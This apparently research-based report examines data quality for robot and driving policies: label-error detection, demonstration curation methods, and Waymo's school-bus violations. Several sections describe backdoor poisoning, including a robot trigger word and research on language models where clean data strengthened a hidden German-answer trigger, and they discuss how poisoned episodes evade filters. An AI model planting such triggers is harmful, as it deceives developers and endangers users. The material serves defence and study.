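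The projection of 230 episodes also leaves out a stage of training. In the experiment, the poisoned episodes were in the data used for the last stage. In practice, developers pretrain SmolVLA on the community collection and then adapt it with their own demonstrations, and this further training may weaken a backdoor. Backdoors in the language models of Hu and colleagues survived several such stages, but nobody has run the equivalent test on a robot policy pretrained on community data.

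### When clean data strengthens the poison

Researchers have so far disagreed about whether clean data dilutes poison or has no effect on it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reported cases in which clean data made the poison stronger.

In the main experiment, a language model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the model on them, because earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a habit from such data even when the habit isn't visible in it. The copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users to the training data, the copy gave German answers to 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

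Extra training time did not explain the change. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German answers, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time. When the total stayed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% with three in ten lists poisoned and disappeared when all of them were poisoned.

An image classifier behaved similarly. Clarke and colleagues took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in one corner and labelled them all as 7. The classifier learned to call those digits 7 whenever it saw the patch. In training, it had seen 5, 6, 8 and 9 only without the patch and with correct labels, and it called just 9.8% of them 7 when they carried the patch. That figure rose to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, but fell to 6.2%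 when they instead added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9.

Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned lists, the task of continuing a number sequence and the name Michael always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. It attributes the German mainly to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and ordinary questions do not involve number sequences. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Their simplified formula for the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

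L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n)),

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. With only 50 poisoned examples, the same clean data gives 0.03.

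The formula can reconcile parts of the dispute. When there is plenty of similar clean data, the last term almost disappears and the number of poisoned examples decides the result, as Souly and colleagues found. When similar clean data is scarce, the mixture matters too. The formula does not explain every result. One of the models that Clarke and colleagues tested learned the German habit from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data at all, and at very low poisoned shares more clean data weakened the backdoor again. They also cite earlier experiments in which clean data diluted the poison. In one, poisoning less than about 5% of the human ratings used to train a chatbot failed to produce a backdoor that worked on every request.

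The clean episodes in the "!Imperio" experiment use the same brick, bench and task as the poisoned ones but lack the trigger word, so they may have helped the model learn the backdoor. Bühler and Schutera did not test this by training a model on the poisoned episodes alone. Clarke and colleagues ran their experiments on two small language models and a digit classifier, not on robots.

If the effect occurs in robot policies, developers can't rely on testing a dataset from an unknown contributor by training a policy on it alone. That policy may seem normal, and the backdoor may emerge only when the dataset is combined with the repository's clean data. Developers would therefore also need to test a policy trained on the merged data.

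Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify the source of the data before mixing it, but they have not tested this. The rewriting of SmolVLA's task descriptions would probably have had a similar effect by removing a nonsense trigger word like "!Imperio", leaving some useless demonstrations instead of a backdoor. The projection of 230 episodes does not account for this rewriting. Rewriting the text would not remove a trigger in the camera images.

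### Finding the poisoned episodes by inspection

Suppose a reviewer watches 50 of the 323 episodes, chosen at random. The chance that the sample misses all three poisoned ones is

(273/323) × (272/322) × (271/321) ≈ 0.60,

so the sample includes at least one of them about 40% of the time. If the reviewer recognises a poisoned episode only half the time, the chance of catching the attack falls to about 21%. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the sample would have to contain 204 episodes. At this scale it makes more sense to watch everything, since 323 episodes of 15 seconds last 81 minutes.

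A reviewer would have recognised these episodes easily, because each one repeats a single camera image throughout and has a nonsense word in its description. A frozen-camera check or a list of the distinct task descriptions would have found them without sampling, though a check of the file format alone would not. In a community collection full of descriptions like "lerobot_test", however, one more odd word attracts little attention. A trigger like the one in *State Backdoor* is a slight change in the arm's starting position, which does not appear in the description.

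For larger collections, a reviewer's chance of finding a poisoned episode depends on whether an attack needs a fixed number of them or a fixed share of the data. If an attacker needs 230 poisoned episodes among SmolVLA's 22,900 community episodes, a random sample of 50 includes at least one about 39% of the time. If three are enough, the chance drops to about 0.7%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the three, a reviewer would have to watch about 14,500 episodes, or 62 hours of video from a single camera, unless records of origin narrowed the search.

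## Finding unintended errors in driving labels and robot demonstrations

Unintended errors are often easier to find than deliberate poisoning because they are more common. Roboflow (2020), a company that makes computer-vision tools, checked by hand the 15,000 images in a public driving dataset from Udacity, an online school, and found faults in 4,986 of them (33%). At that rate, a reviewer checking ten random images would have had a 98% chance of seeing at least one with a fault. Thousands of students were using the dataset to build an open-source self-driving car.

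A label in a driving dataset usually gives an object's type and a box around it. The Udacity labels left out thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists. The dataset had no labels for 217 images that showed cars, trucks, street lights or pedestrians. Other images had boxes around nothing, duplicate boxes or boxes that were far too large. A missing box does more harm than a missing image, because training treats everything outside the boxes as background. When the detector correctly finds an unlabelled pedestrian, its loss goes up, and the next update makes it a little more likely to ignore similar pedestrians.

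Roboflow corrected the labels and released a new version. Other developers had already made about 1,800 copies of the original repository, and correcting one copy doesn't change the others.

Newer checks have found similar faults in benchmark datasets. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) lists 17,371 missing boxes, 5,533 misplaced ones and 829 with the wrong object type in the training images of KITTI, a long-established driving dataset. Most of the errors involve small objects. The count depends on how certain an error must be to be included, and it covers parts of the images that KITTI's creators marked to be ignored, so not all of these are mistakes by the original labellers.

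### Ranking suspicious labels with Fixy

A company that records new driving data every day can't check all of it by hand. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes a program called Fixy that helps expert auditors decide where to look first. The researchers, from Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute, worked with recordings from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Outside companies had drawn three-dimensional boxes around the objects in the recordings. The worst mistakes were objects that the labellers had missed.

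To find objects that human labellers missed, Fixy runs a trained detector that draws its own boxes on the same recording. Fixy treats two boxes as the same object if they overlap by more than half, and links each object's boxes over time into a track. It then excludes every track that contains a human label. Each remaining track is either a real object that the labellers missed or a false detection.

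Fixy separates the two by asking how ordinary each track looks. From earlier human labels, it learns how common each box volume and each speed is for cars, trucks, pedestrians and motorcycles. A track's score is the average of the logarithms of these likelihoods:

score = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ) / k.

The score is the sum of the log likelihoods divided by their number, k, which makes short and long tracks comparable. In Kang and colleagues' worked example, the labellers had missed a black truck within 25 metres of the car. Suppose the detector draws a box around it in two consecutive frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 metres per second. If these three values have likelihoods of 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the score is (ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17. False detections tend to jump about or change size, which lowers their scores. If the truck's box had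 jumped far enough between frames to reduce the speed's likelihood to 0.001, the score would have been −2.95 and the track would have ranked lower.

Fixy ranks the most plausible detections first when searching for missing labels. To find the detector's own mistakes, it reverses the ranking, so the least plausible tracks come first.

Kang and colleagues tried Fixy on a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft and found label errors in 32 of the 46 scenes used for validation. The company that had labelled the data also worked for Waymo, Uber and Cruise, according to Stanford DAWN's *Finding Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022). Errors in validation scenes distort comparisons between models, because a detector is penalised for finding a truck that the labellers missed.

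About 69% of Fixy's ten highest-ranked suspects per Lyft scene were real errors, compared with 39% for the better version of an earlier method based on hand-written rules. The 69% figure covers only scenes in which the researchers had already found errors. It would be lower across a whole dataset, because every suspect in an error-free scene is a false alarm. In one 15-second scene from the researchers' own data, an exhaustive check found 24 missing objects, and Fixy had ranked 18 of them among its top ten suspects for their type. Fixy also found a motorcycle, visible for less than a second, that the institute's own audit had missed.

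Fixy can't find an unlabeled object that the detector also misses. It ignores tracks of one or two frames, so it also misses objects that appear very briefly. Because it learns what is normal from earlier labels, it is poorly suited to finding mistakes that those labels repeat consistently.

### Errors that look normal

A labelling program consistently misplaces moving objects if it treats a lidar scan as a single instant. A lidar scans its surroundings bit by bit, so it records different objects, and different sides of the same object, at slightly different moments. A car travelling at 90 kilometres per hour moves 2.5 metres during a scan of a tenth of a second. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports boxes misplaced by up to that distance in two public datasets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes. These boxes have normal volumes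 and speeds, so Fixy's features would probably not single them out. Correcting them changed benchmark results by more than a new method typically improves on the previous best one.

Data can also be unsuitable for its purpose because it is old or heavily processed. The robotaxi operator Waymo has published 103,354 driving clips, each 20 seconds long, which researchers use to model how vehicles interact. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* that the clips have not changed since 2021. Later versions added details such as camera data and traffic signals, but no new driving. Waymo also uses later frames to calculate each vehicle's position at a given moment, which removes sensor noise but can smooth away sudden braking.

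To check the Waymo dataset against an independent source, Zhang and colleagues filmed driverless taxis in Phoenix from a helicopter in January 2023. They measured the error in their own position measurements and corrected for it. Vehicles in the Waymo clips kept longer gaps and braked less sharply than the taxis filmed in Phoenix. When a Phoenix robotaxi started behind a human driver at a green light, it followed about two seconds later, a shorter interval than any in the Waymo data, although there were only seven such cases. In 38 episodes of braking to a stop, the Phoenix taxis differed more from the taxis in the Waymo clips than the Waymo clips differed from one another.

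Zhang and colleagues can't tell how much of the difference comes from smoothing, newer driving software, or the streets of one city. Their statistical test also overstates its certainty because it treats 29,450 comparisons as independent, although all involve the same 38 episodes. Still, a policy trained on these clips to predict how closely robotaxis follow other cars would probably predict gaps that are too long for Phoenix in 2023, an error reviewers couldn't find by checking the boxes one at a time.

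*Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) describes traffic signals that are missing, have an unknown colour or have the wrong colour. Zhang and colleagues cite a count in which 71.7% of signal states were unknown or missing. If a car stops at a red light that the data omit, a policy trained on the clip is given an example of a car stopping for no apparent reason. These findings concern the public release, not the data Waymo uses to train its own cars.

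### Judging a demonstration by its effect

A reviewer can check whether a box belongs around a truck by looking at the recording. Robot demonstrations often have no comparable reference. If an operator nudges a cup twice before grasping it, the episode accurately records what the operator did, but the nudges may be clumsy or a useful recovery. Whether the episode belongs in the training data depends on how the policy behaves after learning from it together with the rest of the dataset.

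Training policies with and without each episode would show that episode's effect, but it is too slow. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports that adapting π0, a vision-language-action model, to a single task took about 15 hours. Repeating this for each of 120 demonstrations would take 75 days before any testing. The tests would also have to be very long, since removing one episode in 120 usually changes the success rate too little for a few dozen trials to detect.

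An influence function estimates the result of this experiment without the retraining. Let n be the number of training examples, ℓ the loss on the example in question, L the average loss over all of them, and f any measure of the trained model's performance. Removing the example changes the performance by approximately

change in f ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ.

The symbol ∇ means the gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each of the model's parameters changes. The gradient ∇ℓ shows the direction in which the example pulls the parameters. H is the curvature of L. Where L curves sharply, the other examples keep one example from moving the parameters far, so the formula divides by H. The gradient ∇f shows whether that movement helps or hurts performance.

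The steering example from the start of this report has only one parameter, the angle x, so the formula can be worked by hand. Of 100 drives, 90 steer 0 degrees and 10 steer 30, and the policy learns x = 3. For one of the drives at 30 degrees, the loss is (x − 30)², with a slope of 2 × (3 − 30) = −54. The curvature of the average loss is 2. Let f be −x², the negative of the squared error on a trusted drive that goes straight, which has a slope of −6. The formula gives

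(1/100) × (−6) × (1/2) × (−54) = 1.62,

so removing that drive should reduce the test error from 9 to 7.38. Retraining on the other 99 drives gives an angle of 2.73 degrees and an error of 7.44, so the estimate is close. For one of the straight drives, the same calculation gives −0.18, which means that removing it would make the policy slightly worse.

In this example the performance measure is a formula. A robot's success rate is not, because it depends on friction, weight and everything else that happens between the policy's first action and its last. CUPID gets around this by running the policy and working backwards from the results:

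1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it on the robot several times. Give each trial an outcome R of +1 if the robot completes the task and −1 if it fails.
3. Take one action from a trial and one from a demonstration. Estimate how much training on the demonstrated action made the policy more likely to take the action in the trial.
4. Add up these estimates for every pair of actions, multiply the sum by the outcome of the trial, and average over all trials. The result is the demonstration's score.
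5. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores and train a new policy on the rest.

If s′ and a′ are a situation and action from a trial, and s and a are a situation and action from the demonstration, the estimate in step 3 is

A = −∇log π(a′|s′) · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(s, a),

where π(a′|s′) is the probability that the policy takes action a′ in situation s′. With m trials of T steps each, the score in step 4 is

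score = (1/m) × Σ over trials of (R/T) × Σ over pairs of A.

Suppose the sum for a demonstration, after division by T, is 2 in a successful trial and 5 in a failed one. Its score over these two trials is (2 − 5) / 2 = −1.5, which is negative because the demonstration contributed more to the failure than to the success. The method relies on a result from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Using this result, a developer can estimate how the success rate depends on the policy's parameters from the outcomes of trials and the probabilities of the actions taken in them, without a model of the robot's physics.

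Agia and colleagues used several approximations to apply the method to diffusion policies. These policies don't provide a convenient probability for their actions. Using the training loss instead gave poor results, and the demonstrations ranked as most influential often had little to do with the action in question. The researchers replaced both the probability and the loss with another quantity that had worked better for image generators. They also compressed each gradient to 4,000 numbers. Because of these approximations, the mathematical argument explains only why the method might work, and the evidence that it does work comes from the experiments.

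### What CUPID kept and removed

Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on a real robot arm with three tasks, each of which had a different problem in its data. They used 25 trials per task to score the demonstrations and another 25 to test each new policy.

In the first task, the robot tied a rope in a figure of eight. The 160 demonstrations ranged from smooth to full of retries. Using CUPID to remove demonstrations from the training set or to choose new ones to add improved the original policy's success rate by 38%, averaged across the two uses. A variant that also penalised erratic demonstrations did even better.

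The second task was to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. In 80 of the 120 demonstrations the operator slid the bin, and in the other 40 picked it up and moved it first. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which the cameras couldn't show, so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After CUPID curated the data, the policy succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. DemInf, an established quality measure that favours predictable demonstrations, rated the pick-and-place episodes as worse because they varied more, and policies trained on its selection went on sliding. The variant of CUPID that had done best with the rope had the same problem.

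In the third task, the robot pulled a book from a shelf. It had to pull the book vertically if another was lying on top, and could pull it horizontally if not. Most of the demonstrations filmed against a white background showed a horizontal pull, so the policy learned to pull horizontally whenever the background was white, even when there was a book on top, which then fell. CUPID raised the success rate from 44% to 84% by removing many of the horizontal pulls with a white background. Those demonstrations were correct, but there were too many of them compared with vertical pulls against the same background.

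In simulated tasks, removing data didn't always help. For lifting an object, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best result. For fitting a square part, removing almost any of the demonstrations made the policy worse, including those that people had rated as low quality. On a harder two-arm task, the variant of CUPID that also considers quality used fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations and outperformed a published policy.

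### Comparing episodes with trusted demonstrations

CUPID needs robot trials, which take time and may be unsafe with a poor policy. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, use a small set of good demonstrations instead. For every moment in a training episode, they compare its gradient with the gradient of each moment in the good demonstrations. The score is the highest similarity found, which can be written as

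score(s, a) = max over trusted (s′, a′) of g(s′, a′) · g(s, a),

where g is the gradient scaled to length 1. A high score means that training on this moment changes the policy in much the same way as training on some moment in a good demonstration. Lee and colleagues then average the scores over the episode and keep the episodes with the highest averages.

The method takes the maximum because most of the trusted data is irrelevant to any one moment. For example, a demonstration of lifting a can is little help in judging how the arm reached it. The method keeps or discards whole episodes because, when it selected individual moments, it chose too many grasps and too few approaches, and the resulting policy succeeded less often.

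In simulation, the task was to put a drink can in the correct bin. Half of the 200 training episodes were failures, and there were 10 trusted demonstrations. The policy trained on the selected episodes succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method, which picks episodes with similar motion. On a real arm that had to grasp a banana, 40 of the 100 training episodes were failures. The policy succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the best competing method on that task, Behavior Retrieval, which picks episodes whose situations and actions resemble the trusted ones. About 16% of the retained data still came from failed attempts, down from 41% before selection.

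In another test, the 80 training episodes showed the robot moving a peach, a mango, a snack or some gum, but never a banana. Lee and colleagues kept the half that scored highest against ten banana demonstrations, and the resulting policy successfully moved a banana 93.3% of the time. The excluded episodes were less useful for that purpose, but they were not bad.

The failures in the first two tests were obvious, such as a gripper closing beside the banana. A person could have marked them by watching 100 short videos, and a success label recorded with each episode would have made the search unnecessary. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used less obvious faults in *RoboDrop*. The four real tasks were hanging a cup on a rack, putting pens in a holder, stacking cups, and putting a roll of tape in a drawer. For each task, skilled operators recorded 80 episodes and unskilled operators recorded 20.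 The unskilled episodes included failed grasps, wasted movements and repeated corrections.

RoboDrop also compares gradients, but does so while a policy is training. In a single pass through the data, it compares each frame with the ten most similar-looking frames from trusted demonstrations of the same task, and scores the frame as training reaches it. It averages the scores over each episode to decide which episodes to remove, then discards the policy from this first pass and trains a new one on the rest. In a simulated task, Xu and colleagues found that the program became noticeably worse at telling skilled from unskilled operators when it compared each frame with the average of all trusted demonstrations. It also became worse when it scored every frame at a single point in training.

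On the real robot, removing the lowest-scoring 20% of episodes raised the average success rate from 35% to 63.75%. The table gives the number of successes in 20 trials for each task.

| Task | No filtering | Quality over Quantity, 20% removed | Behavior Retrieval, 20% removed | RoboDrop, 20% removed | RoboDrop, automatic amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang cup | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Tidy pens | 7 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
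| Stack cups | 10 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Drawer | 9 | 11 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| All 80 trials | 28 | 37 | 47 | 51 | 54 |

The improvement from 28 successes to 51 is far too large to be chance. RoboDrop's lead over Behavior Retrieval is four trials in 80, which could easily be chance, so the experiment shows that filtering helped but not that RoboDrop was the best filter. Quality over Quantity gained much less here than in Lee and colleagues' own tests. Xu and colleagues ran it themselves, on different tasks and on clumsy episodes instead of outright failures, and any of these differences might explain the smaller gain.

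Simulated tests gave a cleaner comparison because the researchers deliberately corrupted 10% of the episodes and so knew exactly which were bad. They either added noise to the actions or shifted the actions two seconds out of step with the images. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% of episodes raised the success rate from 84.0% to 91.6% for the shifted data and from 91.3% to 95.1% for the noisy data. Removing exactly the corrupted episodes would have given about 95% and 96%, respectively. Removing a random 10% made almost no difference.

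### What the methods need and what they cost

All three methods rely on trustworthy information from outside the dataset. CUPID needs trials under realistic conditions. The bin experiment worked because the robot attempted the task with the altered bin. With the original bin, sliding would have succeeded and CUPID would have had no basis for favouring lifting. Agia and colleagues found that the ranking settled after 25 to 50 trials for two simulated tasks, and after 50 to 100 for the hardest.

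Quality over Quantity used 10 to 20 good demonstrations per experiment, and RoboDrop used 10 per task on the real robot. That is manageable for a company that teaches a robot four tasks, but a shared repository like Hugging Face's third community collection contains 791 datasets. If each dataset covered one task, ten trusted demonstrations per task would mean recording 7,910 episodes on dozens of types of robot. Lee and colleagues also assume that the trusted demonstrations come from the same kind of robot as the rest of the data.

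Lee and colleagues showed one way to filter demonstrations without a trusted set, using a cabinet-opening task. They trained a policy on all 150 episodes, including 50 failures, and ran it 20 times. They then scored the episodes using the 5 successful runs as good examples and the 15 failed runs as bad ones, so an episode lost points if it resembled the failures. A policy trained on the 100 highest-scoring episodes did better than the original. Someone still had to judge whether each of the 20 runs had succeeded.

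The methods also take a lot of computing. Agia and colleagues estimate that scoring a full dataset with CUPID takes about as much computing as training a policy. Since the developer has to train one policy before scoring and another afterwards, the whole process takes about three times as much as training once. For RoboDrop, the first pass through the data took an average of 4.5 hours per real-robot task on four high-end graphics processors. Developers can reduce the computing by curating with a small model and training a large one on the result. Agia and colleagues found that data selected with a small diffusion policy also improved π0, although π0 had already been trained on a large and varied dataset.

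### How much to remove

Developers can't tell from a ranking alone how many demonstrations to keep. Agia and colleagues leave this as an open problem. In their simulated tasks, the best share to keep ranged from 15% to nearly everything, which suggests that no fixed share will work everywhere. When Lee and colleagues knew how many episodes were successful because they had designed the experiment, they kept that many. Otherwise they kept half, and they recommend that developers try several amounts, each of which requires another round of training and testing.

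The 20% removed in the RoboDrop experiment was close to the share of episodes that came from unskilled operators, which was 20 of the 90 under review. When Xu and colleagues removed only 10%, success fell to 50%, and when they removed 30% it was 61.25%. Leaving in bad episodes seems to have done more harm than losing a few good ones, at least for these tasks.

RoboDrop has an optional rule for choosing how many episodes to remove. It checks whether the episode scores look like one bell curve or two. If one curve fits better, it keeps everything. If two fit better, it removes the episodes that have more than an 80% chance of belonging to the lower-scoring curve. On the real robot, the rule removed between 17 and 21 of the 90 episodes per task, and the success rate was 67.5%. In the drawer task, 4 of the 21 episodes it removed came from skilled operators.

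Xu and colleagues also varied the share of unskilled episodes from 10% to 40%, and the rule found about 90% of them at every level. It was least accurate at 10%, where on average about 16% of the episodes it removed were good. A developer with a cleaner dataset might therefore lose more good data for each bad episode found. They didn't test a dataset with no bad episodes, where the best choice would be to remove nothing.

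### Losing rare but useful behaviour

In the bin experiment, the useful behaviour was less common and less tidy than the alternative, and quality measures penalized it for both. CUPID kept it because the trials showed that the common behaviour failed. Methods based on trusted demonstrations don't use trial results. If all ten trusted demonstrations had shown an operator sliding the bin, lifting it would probably have looked like a mistake, because training on it pulls the policy in a different direction. Taking the maximum, as Lee and colleagues do, reduces this risk, since one trusted example of lifting is enough to give other lifting demonstrations a good score. Neither they nor Xu and colleagues tested their methods on a dataset with a rare strategy that later turned out to be needed.

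Recoveries present a similar difficulty. RoboDrop gave a low rating to an episode in which the operator knocks over a cup and makes repeated corrections. Such recoveries can be useful, but success still rose after the low-rated episodes were removed. With only 90 episodes and fairly short tasks, the policy may have gained more from consistent data than it lost from having fewer recoveries. Recoveries could matter more on a longer task, where small errors have more time to build up. Developers can test this by including a few trials that start from an awkward position, such as with the cup already on its side.

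### Deliberate poisoning

Neither Fixy nor any of the three methods for demonstrations was tested against deliberate poisoning in these studies. They were tested on labellers' oversights, failed attempts, clumsy operation, misleading backgrounds, and noise the researchers added at random. A filter for such faults may or may not catch data poisoned by an attacker who knows how it works.

CUPID would be weak at finding backdoors, because it scores a demonstration by its effect on what the policy does in trials, and a backdoor has almost no effect until its trigger appears. In the "!Imperio" experiment, trials with normal instructions would have given the three poisoned episodes scores close to zero, while demonstrations that caused ordinary failures would have had negative scores and been removed first. If the trials had included the word "!Imperio", the poisoned episodes would have had some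 of the lowest scores in the dataset, but a developer who knew the word could search the task descriptions for it instead.

RoboDrop might do better against that attack, since it doesn't need the trigger to appear. The fixed arm position in the poisoned episodes conflicts with what a trusted demonstration does in a similar-looking frame, so those episodes would probably have ranked near the bottom. The automatic rule might still have kept them, because three episodes among 323 are hardly enough to form a second bell curve. Removing a fixed 10% would have caught them, along with about 29 clean episodes. An attacker could then poison only a second or two of an otherwise good demonstration, so that the episode's average score stays high.

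## Waymo and the Austin school buses

In the school year that began in August 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, repeatedly recorded Waymo's robotaxis driving past buses that had stopped for children. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall in December. That month it also recorded new data with buses that the school district supplied, but more violations followed.

When a school bus in Texas flashes its red lights and swings out the stop sign on its side, drivers must stop and stay stopped. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and it counts violations from the footage.

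### The August release and the recall

Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the release changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. The cars already had a feature for making way for priority vehicles, including school buses. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes treated itself as blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's signals were still active. Waymo doesn't state whether the new prediction method came from new training data, a new model or hand-written code.

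The earliest event Waymo attributes to this behaviour happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then carried on. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and along its left side while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report on the Atlanta incident. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes earlier incidents as likely, since the cars were covering about two million miles a week. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo replied that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle.

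Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it also told Austin ISD by letter that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November with *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), which listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo declined, a district official told FOX 7 Austin (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, 2025).

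Those five violations don't prove that the fix failed. Cars received it over twelve days, so a car that passed a bus on 10 November may still have had the old software. To tell whether a violation occurred despite the fix, investigators need to know which version the car was running at the time. NHTSA requested this information from Waymo on 3 December in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

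On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would pause service and whether it planned a recall, in an email published as Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The recall changed no cars, because all of them had received the new software by 17 November. The later violations therefore show the failure of only one repair. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, treats the recall as another failed fix.

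### Seven buses in a parking lot

In early December, Austin ISD's head of transportation, Kris Hafezizadeh, offered Waymo school buses and a parking lot for testing. Waymo brought two cars, and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers. School Transportation News reports that the session lasted four hours. In a statement to The Independent (*Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*, 2026), Waymo called the session a joint "data collection of various light patterns and conditions" and said it was reviewing what it had learned.

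A session like this can supply reliable labels because the developer knows the true state of the bus at every moment when someone on board switches the signals on and off. A labeller who works from street recordings has to judge the state from the images and may get it wrong, as the errors in public driving data show. Even in a controlled session, each label has to cover a sequence of images, because the lamps go dark between flashes and a single image of an active bus can show them unlit. Recording each bus from the same place with its signals both on and off also helps to keep a network from relying on the background, as the robot that pulled books from a shelf did.

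Two cars recording for four hours produce at most eight hours of data. At ten images a second, that would be 288,000 images per camera, but they would show only seven buses in one place, while the district alone has 519.

Recordings of parked buses are also poor training data for correcting the fault that Waymo described in its recall. The car had noticed the bus and yielded to it, then wrongly predicted who was in whose way. In a parking lot, no traffic is waiting behind the bus, no children are crossing, and the bus isn't about to continue its route. Learning to recognise more light patterns would not correct the prediction. It would not have helped in Atlanta either, if Waymo is right that the car could not see the lights. Recordings from that angle could teach a car to be cautious around any stopped school bus, but someone would have to think of collecting them.

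The recordings could also be used to test whether new software recognises active signals on buses it has not seen in training, but not whether the car then remains stopped, since that depends on how it interprets the traffic around it.

Hafezizadeh said that Waymo's cars committed another two or three violations after the session. These violations are little evidence about the value of the data, because Waymo was still reviewing the data in January and may not have used it to change any software by then.

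### Counts that differ

On 1 December the district published videos of the violations. Waymo had by then received its twentieth citation of the school year, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). The total kept growing, but the published figures are inconsistent. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives a lower number for late January than the district had given two weeks earlier.

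| Date | Count for Austin | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | 19 violations | Austin ISD |
| 1 December 2025 | 20 citations | Las Vegas Review-Journal |
| 19 December 2025 | At least 22 violations | The Independent |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 violations | School Transportation News |
| 29 January 2026 | 23 violations | Blad |

In its recall report of 10 December, Waymo acknowledged only 12 citations. It counted only those it had linked to the recalled behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, while the district counted every time a Waymo car passed a stopped bus. Koopman argues that the recall's explanation does not fit the videos, because many of the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down. The recall concerned cars that yielded and then drove on, so at least some of the violations probably had another cause.

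The Atlanta cases also suggest that the problem predates the release that Waymo blames. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases since May 2025, three months before that release. By the end of January 2026, the count had risen to nine.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), published on 3 March, presents the NTSB's preliminary findings on a violation that occurred on 12 January, almost two months after Waymo had finished installing the fix.

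At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars in the next lane then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from a distance, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed while it waited for an answer. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

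The recalled behaviour does not explain this violation. The car stopped and waited until a person gave it false information, so the violation would have happened even if the November update worked as intended. Better recognition of active signals might have prevented it, because the car would not have needed to ask. The recordings from the parking lot are directly relevant to recognising those signals.

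The assistant's answer was a wrong label, and the car acted on it within moments, whereas mislabelled training data does its damage slowly. Waymo has not said whether it trains its software on such answers. If it does, this one could cause further harm by labelling a flashing school bus as inactive. Waymo could catch the error by checking the answer against the footage from the bus, which clearly shows the stop arms.

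### Waymo's claim of improvement

When Waymo announced the recall, it said its updates had improved performance around school buses to a level "better than human drivers". In January it told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. It has published no figures to support either claim.

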